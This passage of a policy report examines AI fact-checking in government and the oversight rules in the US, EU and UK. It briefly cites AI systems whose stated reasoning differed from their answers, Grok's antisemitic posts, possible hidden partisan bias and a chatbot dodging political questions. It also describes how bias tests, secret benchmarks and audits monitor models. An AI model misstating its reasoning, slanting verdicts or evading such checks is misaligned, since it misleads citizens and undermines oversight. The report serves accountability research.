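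A second objection is that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its answer. For example, DeepSeek's written reasoning about traffic lights included a correction that its reply left out. Defenders can point out that people also invent reasons after the fact, and that American courts are reluctant to examine officials' motives.

Readers can check a single verdict against the documents the model cites. If a spending bill shows that salaries stayed frozen, a verdict saying so is sound however the model reached it. But checking verdicts one at a time may not reveal a bias across many of them, because a model could be stricter with one party's claims and still cite genuine documents each time. An operator could test for this by changing only the speaker's name and seeing whether the verdict changes.

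The operator can also change a model without telling anyone, as Grok's history shows. Newspaper owners interfere with their papers too, but an owner who wants a subject dropped usually needs the cooperation of editors and reporters, any of whom may object or make the request public. One person can edit a system prompt, and the new instruction applies to every user. Lazar's concern about concentrated power fits this case well.

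Relying on models may weaken people's ability to check facts themselves. The direct evidence is weak, because the month-long study by Rani and colleagues had no comparison group. Many users also have little of this skill to lose, since few people read spending bills before ChatGPT appeared.

The worry is more serious for professionals. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that developers need public debate to discover their systems' mistakes. If newsrooms close and officials stop reading the rules, fewer people will be able to tell when a model is wrong. Lange hopes that staff will keep their skills if they have to look for reasons to overrule the system, but they may stop looking if they rarely find any.

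### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want to make providers responsible for "careless speech", meaning answers that look authoritative but are inaccurate, one-sided or incomplete, give no sign of uncertainty, or lack proper sources. Unlike libel, which harms an identifiable person, careless speech does a little harm to many people and gradually erodes shared knowledge. They compare it to environmental damage, which is similarly hard to trace to a single victim.

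A 2024 review of European law found only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular professions and sectors. The most promising precedent was a German case in which a businessman sued Google because its autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. The Federal Court of Justice sided with him in 2013, on the grounds that Google's own software had produced the suggestions and that users expect them to have some basis. However, Google had to act only after someone told it about the problem.

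The proposed duty would also cover errors that damage nobody's reputation. Providers would have to bring their models closer to the evidence, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do this and involve the public on contentious topics. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty therefore concerns how a provider establishes and justifies claims, and does not require agreement with an official list of facts.

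This makes the proposal less dangerous than its name suggests, but problems remain. The paper acknowledges that often only an expert can spot careless speech, so a regulator would struggle to prove it answer by answer. Checking whether a provider tests its model and corrects known errors would be easier. The demand for varied sources could also backfire, since an answer that gave equal space to the view that Congress received a 21% raise would be misleading. The paper is mainly concerned with established debates, but someone still has to decide which debates are genuine.

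The duty also falls on providers and on commercial products built with their models. If a ministry instructed an accurate model to leave out inconvenient facts, the model's answers would be careless speech even though the provider had done nothing wrong. The duty would have to apply to operators as well to cover government chatbots.

### What greater accuracy would change

If models become much more accurate, some of these objections will lose their force and others won't.

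| Objection | Would greater accuracy answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases go wrong | Largely | Abstention and human review |
| Many offices share one error | Partly, since errors would be rarer | Independent appeals |
| Nobody answers for the verdict | No | A named official who can reverse it |
| The stated reasons may not be the real ones | No, though it would matter less | Audit trails and tests with altered details |
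| The operator can change the model unseen | No | A public record of changes and repeated outside tests |
| People lose the ability to check | No, and it could get worse | Regular work without the model |

Supporters of models have a strong reply to the remaining objections. If officials get 10% of decisions wrong and a model gets 1% wrong, an office that rejects the model on procedural grounds will give nine more people in every hundred a wrong decision. Those people have a right to complain too, and an explanation from a person may be little comfort to them.

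The critics' best answer is that the office can use the model and keep the safeguards. If the model is wrong about one person in a hundred, a right of appeal matters most to that person and barely burdens the other 99. A good track record has never been enough to take away that right, just as a prosecutor whose suspects are nearly always guilty still has to prove the next case.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suggest keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions. Even a model that could predict every vote correctly would not justify cancelling an election. They would, however, use language models to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

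It is harder to settle whether models should have authority over questions of fact, because these questions, such as what last month's inflation rate was, have right answers and don't need a vote. Many also arise in offices that neither belong to the informal public sphere nor make democratic decisions. A ministry could let a well-tested model tell people that a rumour about a cash payment is false, provided it corrects mistakes quickly. But a person who has heard the applicant's side and can change the outcome should decide whether a particular applicant lied on a form.

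## Rules for public bodies that use these tools

A benefits office that wants a person rather than a model to decide whether an applicant lied needs a rule requiring it. American rules cover what agencies buy, European Union rules cover what a system is for, and British guidance covers what staff should check. Few of these rules mention fact-checking, so a public body that uses a model to verify claims has to work out what each would require.

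### What American agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory
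- ideological neutrality: the model is nonpartisan and doesn't bend its answers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them

Under the last exception, a chatbot can take a side and still satisfy the second principle if it does so openly. A vendor can meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, says this is easy to do, since some companies already publish their prompts. If a vendor breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

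The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued detailed instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum by its director (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to ask every vendor for a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. For some uses, such as chatbots for the public, an agency may also want the system prompt, a list of what the filters block, and the results of bias tests. The memorandum, M-26-04, expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

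An agency that bought a model to check rumours about benefits would therefore have to write the two principles into the contract, collect the documents and let its staff report answers that break the principles. It would not have to measure how often the model was right, publish the results or give citizens a way to appeal.

The memorandum also focuses on the vendor's instructions, although the agency can add its own. It lists customisable instructions among the features an agency might ask for, but does not require them to be published. If officials told a neutral model to avoid an embarrassing subject, these rules would give the public no right to know. The order also creates no rights that a citizen could enforce in court.

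The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the memorandum more strictly. Requirements for new contracts should include minimum levels of accuracy. Contractors must recheck their systems every year and give written notice before changes that are likely to affect factuality or neutrality. They must also accept that a model's outputs are "advisory only" and may not present them as a replacement for human judgement in decisions with legal or other significant effects. This last clause is close to the rule the benefits office needs, but it binds the contractor, so an official who approved every verdict without reading it would not be in breach.

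### Who judges neutrality

Vendors supply most of the evidence about their own models. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI requires independent evaluation, while M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Feedback on the models also usually goes to the vendor, which has an interest in playing down complaints. Agencies need to add M-26-04's terms to existing contracts only where practicable, so the 18-month contract for Grok that xAI signed in September 2025 could run until about March 2027 without them.

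The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a clause under which the government would also test models itself, without warning and with its own benchmarks. It would have to reveal these benchmarks only if it took action against a contractor, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The first draft, in March, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, but the June draft requires them to "ensure" compliance.

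Under the June draft, contractors would also get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before losing a contract, and the government would have to explain the basis for its finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 3 August.

Tests can measure some kinds of bias. The memorandum gives the example of prompt pairs, where a tester changes one political detail and compares the answers. Suppose an agency submits 500 claims twice, once under a Democrat's name and once under a Republican's, and the verdicts differ on 40. Some verdicts would differ by chance, but without bias each party should get the harsher one about 20 times. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

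A cruder test would compare how many claims by each party the model rates false. If 40 of 100 claims by one party and 25 of 100 by the other really are false, an accurate model will rate 40 and 25 false. It would have to make at least 15 mistakes to produce equal totals, so a contractor could pass this test only by sacrificing truth-seeking for apparent neutrality. Neither the order nor the memorandum specifies which test applies, and if the benchmarks are secret, contractors have to guess which one they will face.

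### Whether the government is defining truth

The main objection is that what counts as truthful may depend on who is in power, as Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told NOTUS in *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) supports the order's aim but warns that a definition of neutrality from Washington would invite politicisation. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to a related proposal from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, arguing that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

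The civil liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) made a more technical case against GSA's first draft. They argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality, and that a clause can't require neutrality while calling one set of views a dogma. GSA has since removed the reference to DEI from its clause, but the order still contains it. In August, EPIC (2026) and three partners replied that words such as "objectivity" were still undefined, which would give the government wide discretion to decide who complies.

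Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) describes how Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. He accused the chatbots of disregarding "objective historical facts", though ranking presidents is largely a matter of opinion. He was not enforcing the federal order, but a federal official who made the same mistake under GSA's clause could threaten a company's contract.

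Critics also doubt that the administration would treat companies equally. Hickok's organisation and others told OMB that Grok broke the neutrality rule, citing its "white genocide" posts, but agencies went on expanding its use. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using models from Anthropic, which he called "woke". That dispute was over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and had little to do with factual accuracy. Neither case involved a formal ruling under the two principles, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials would apply them.

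An author in City Journal who helped the administration define "woke AI" defends the order by arguing that developers build values into every model, so the only question is which ones. Companies can still sell any model they like to other customers. Rozenshtein, who is much more critical of the order's rhetoric, thinks it is probably constitutional because the government may decide what it buys, and he regards the principles as product specifications.

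Rozenshtein also defends a modest version of neutrality. He accepts that no model can be free of values, but thinks one can avoid taking firm, unrequested positions on contested issues. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, suggests a practical test of whether a textbook would give the same information. He told NOTUS that companies understand the terms perfectly well, but conceded that the government needs to do more work on how to enforce neutrality.

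Thayer's test works for the number of electoral votes in 2020, where a textbook and an official count agree, but it works badly for disputed questions, on which textbooks also differ. Under Rozenshtein's legal argument, the order is lawful because a chatbot's answers are the government's own speech, and the government may choose its message. The same doctrine would also allow a partisan official chatbot. Even if the order is legal, that doesn't give citizens a reason to trust the verdicts.

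The worst fear did not come true in America.gov's first days, when its chatbot contradicted the president. But The Straits Times reported that the chatbot then avoided some political questions. A useful benchmark would therefore also count refusals on questions whose answers are clear from official records.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems for uses that it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It also includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

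| Use of a model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Police assess whether a witness statement is reliable | Yes |
| A judge researches the facts of a case | Yes |
| A benefits office checks a statement to decide eligibility | Yes |
| Police advise a council on the risk of disorder at a match | Probably not |
| A ministry's chatbot tells the public whether rumours are true | Generally not |

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and log how it works, state its accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provision on oversight mentions automation bias by name. A body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can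 ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a court or police force in the EU can use such a system without meeting them, though other laws, such as those on data protection and fair trials, still apply.

The list also exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. A tool that only formats a judge's references might qualify. Deloitte's staff used their tools for a similar job in the Australian welfare report, which cited books that don't exist. A task that looks minor can therefore fall outside the rules and still put false material into an official document.

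The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a police force that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to assess evidence in criminal cases may itself take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a user's. Many forces would struggle to meet them because they can't document how a supplier trained its model.

A ministry's public fact-checking bot would normally face only the transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026. People must know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It's less clear whether a reply to one user counts as published text. Neither rule requires the answer to be true, so a bot that wrongly told thousands of people they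 had missed a deadline could still comply by displaying the words "AI assistant".

### British guidance and the courts

The British government's AI Playbook (2025) deals with chatbots more directly. It says that nobody can review each live reply before the user sees it, so departments should test the chatbot fully before launch, keep checking it in use, and let people report answers and trigger a human review. Departments also have to publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public. These measures would suit a fact-checking bot, although the Playbook is guidance and sets no maximum error rate.

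Judges in England and Wales received their first AI guidance in December 2023, and it was revised twice in 2025. The guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It describes chatbots as a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify, though they may help with material the judge already knows. It also recommends against using chatbots for legal research.

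In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited invented judgments in court despite existing professional guidance. It concluded that guidance alone was not enough and that the leaders of the profession had to make sure lawyers followed it. The court also warned that lawyers who do this could face contempt proceedings or referral to their regulator.

American federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, days after the judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew their faulty orders. A task force drew up the guidance, so the timing doesn't show that the withdrawals prompted it. The task force advised users to verify AI output independently and warned against delegating judicial decisions to AI. The stricter rules that both judges introduced in their own chambers were more clearly a response to the faulty orders.

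British police chiefs adopted a covenant on AI in 2023 that committed them to transparency and accountability. It did not prevent the false West Ham match, partly because the force had not authorised the tool that produced it. The inspectorate later called for checks on AI-assisted intelligence. These would help most if analysts gave each AI-derived fact a label such as "found with AI, unconfirmed", and every later document kept that label until someone confirmed the fact with a named source.

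### What the rules require and what works

American and European rules require few of the safeguards that experts most often propose.

| Safeguard | US memorandum M-26-04 | EU duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and change logs | Agency may request prompts; no duty to publish | Documentation for regulators; no duty to publish prompts |
| Links to evidence | Agency may ask for a feature that cites sources | No specific duty |
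| Abstention | Model must acknowledge uncertainty | No specific duty |
| Human sign-off | Left to other federal rules | Trained people must be able to overrule the system |
| Route to correction | Feedback to vendor; reports from agency staff | Right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Independent audit | None | Provider assesses itself for the uses described here |

The evidence for publishing system prompts comes from a few incidents. Publishing Grok's prompts let outsiders see what had changed but did not stop its antisemitic posts, so publication helps people find a cause more than it prevents harm. A useful log would cover the model version, filters and document collection as well as the prompt, since changing any of them can alter a verdict. An operator with good reason to keep a prompt secret could publish a digital fingerprint of each version, so that an auditor could later confirm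 which one was in use.

Links help only when they support the answer and somebody opens them. Chatbots often cite poor sources, as the European broadcasters' audit found, and many users never check them. An operator can use software to open each cited page and test whether a quotation appears there word for word. This check would have exposed Deloitte's quotation from paragraphs that don't exist, but it can't show whether an accurate quotation supports the verdict.

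There is better evidence that abstention reduces wrong verdicts, as GPT-4o's results in 30 languages showed. But models also withhold some right answers when they abstain, and readers may misunderstand an abstention, so a public body should give people someone to ask.

Human sign-off is the most common requirement, and the evidence for it is mixed. The benefit caseworkers did better on average with a chatbot, but they often followed its wrong suggestions, and they couldn't consult the rules. Reviewers who have the documents might do better. They should have to record which source they checked, because a signature alone shows only that someone saw the text.

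Correcting an error after someone complains works to some extent, as it did with the two American court orders, but the correction may not reach people who saw only the first version. A ministry could keep contact addresses for users who want updates and notify them if it withdraws a verdict. It would then need to store who asked what, which is a privacy risk when the questions are about health or debt.

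Independent audits are good at finding errors, and companies sometimes respond, as Amazon did when it paused Alexa's voter guides. There is less evidence that audits make a system more accurate over time, because products also change for other reasons.

Auditors can borrow the idea of secret test questions from GSA's draft. A vendor can't tune its model to pass questions it hasn't seen. An independent body, rather than the government, could hold the questions, change them regularly and publish the old ones with the results. Outsiders could then check whether the test was fair.

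The number of questions matters too. When an auditor grades a random sample and finds no errors at all, a standard rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of answers graded

A perfect score on 300 answers is compatible with an error rate of 1%. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, an auditor would have to grade about 30,000 answers without finding a mistake, and start again whenever the operator changed the model.
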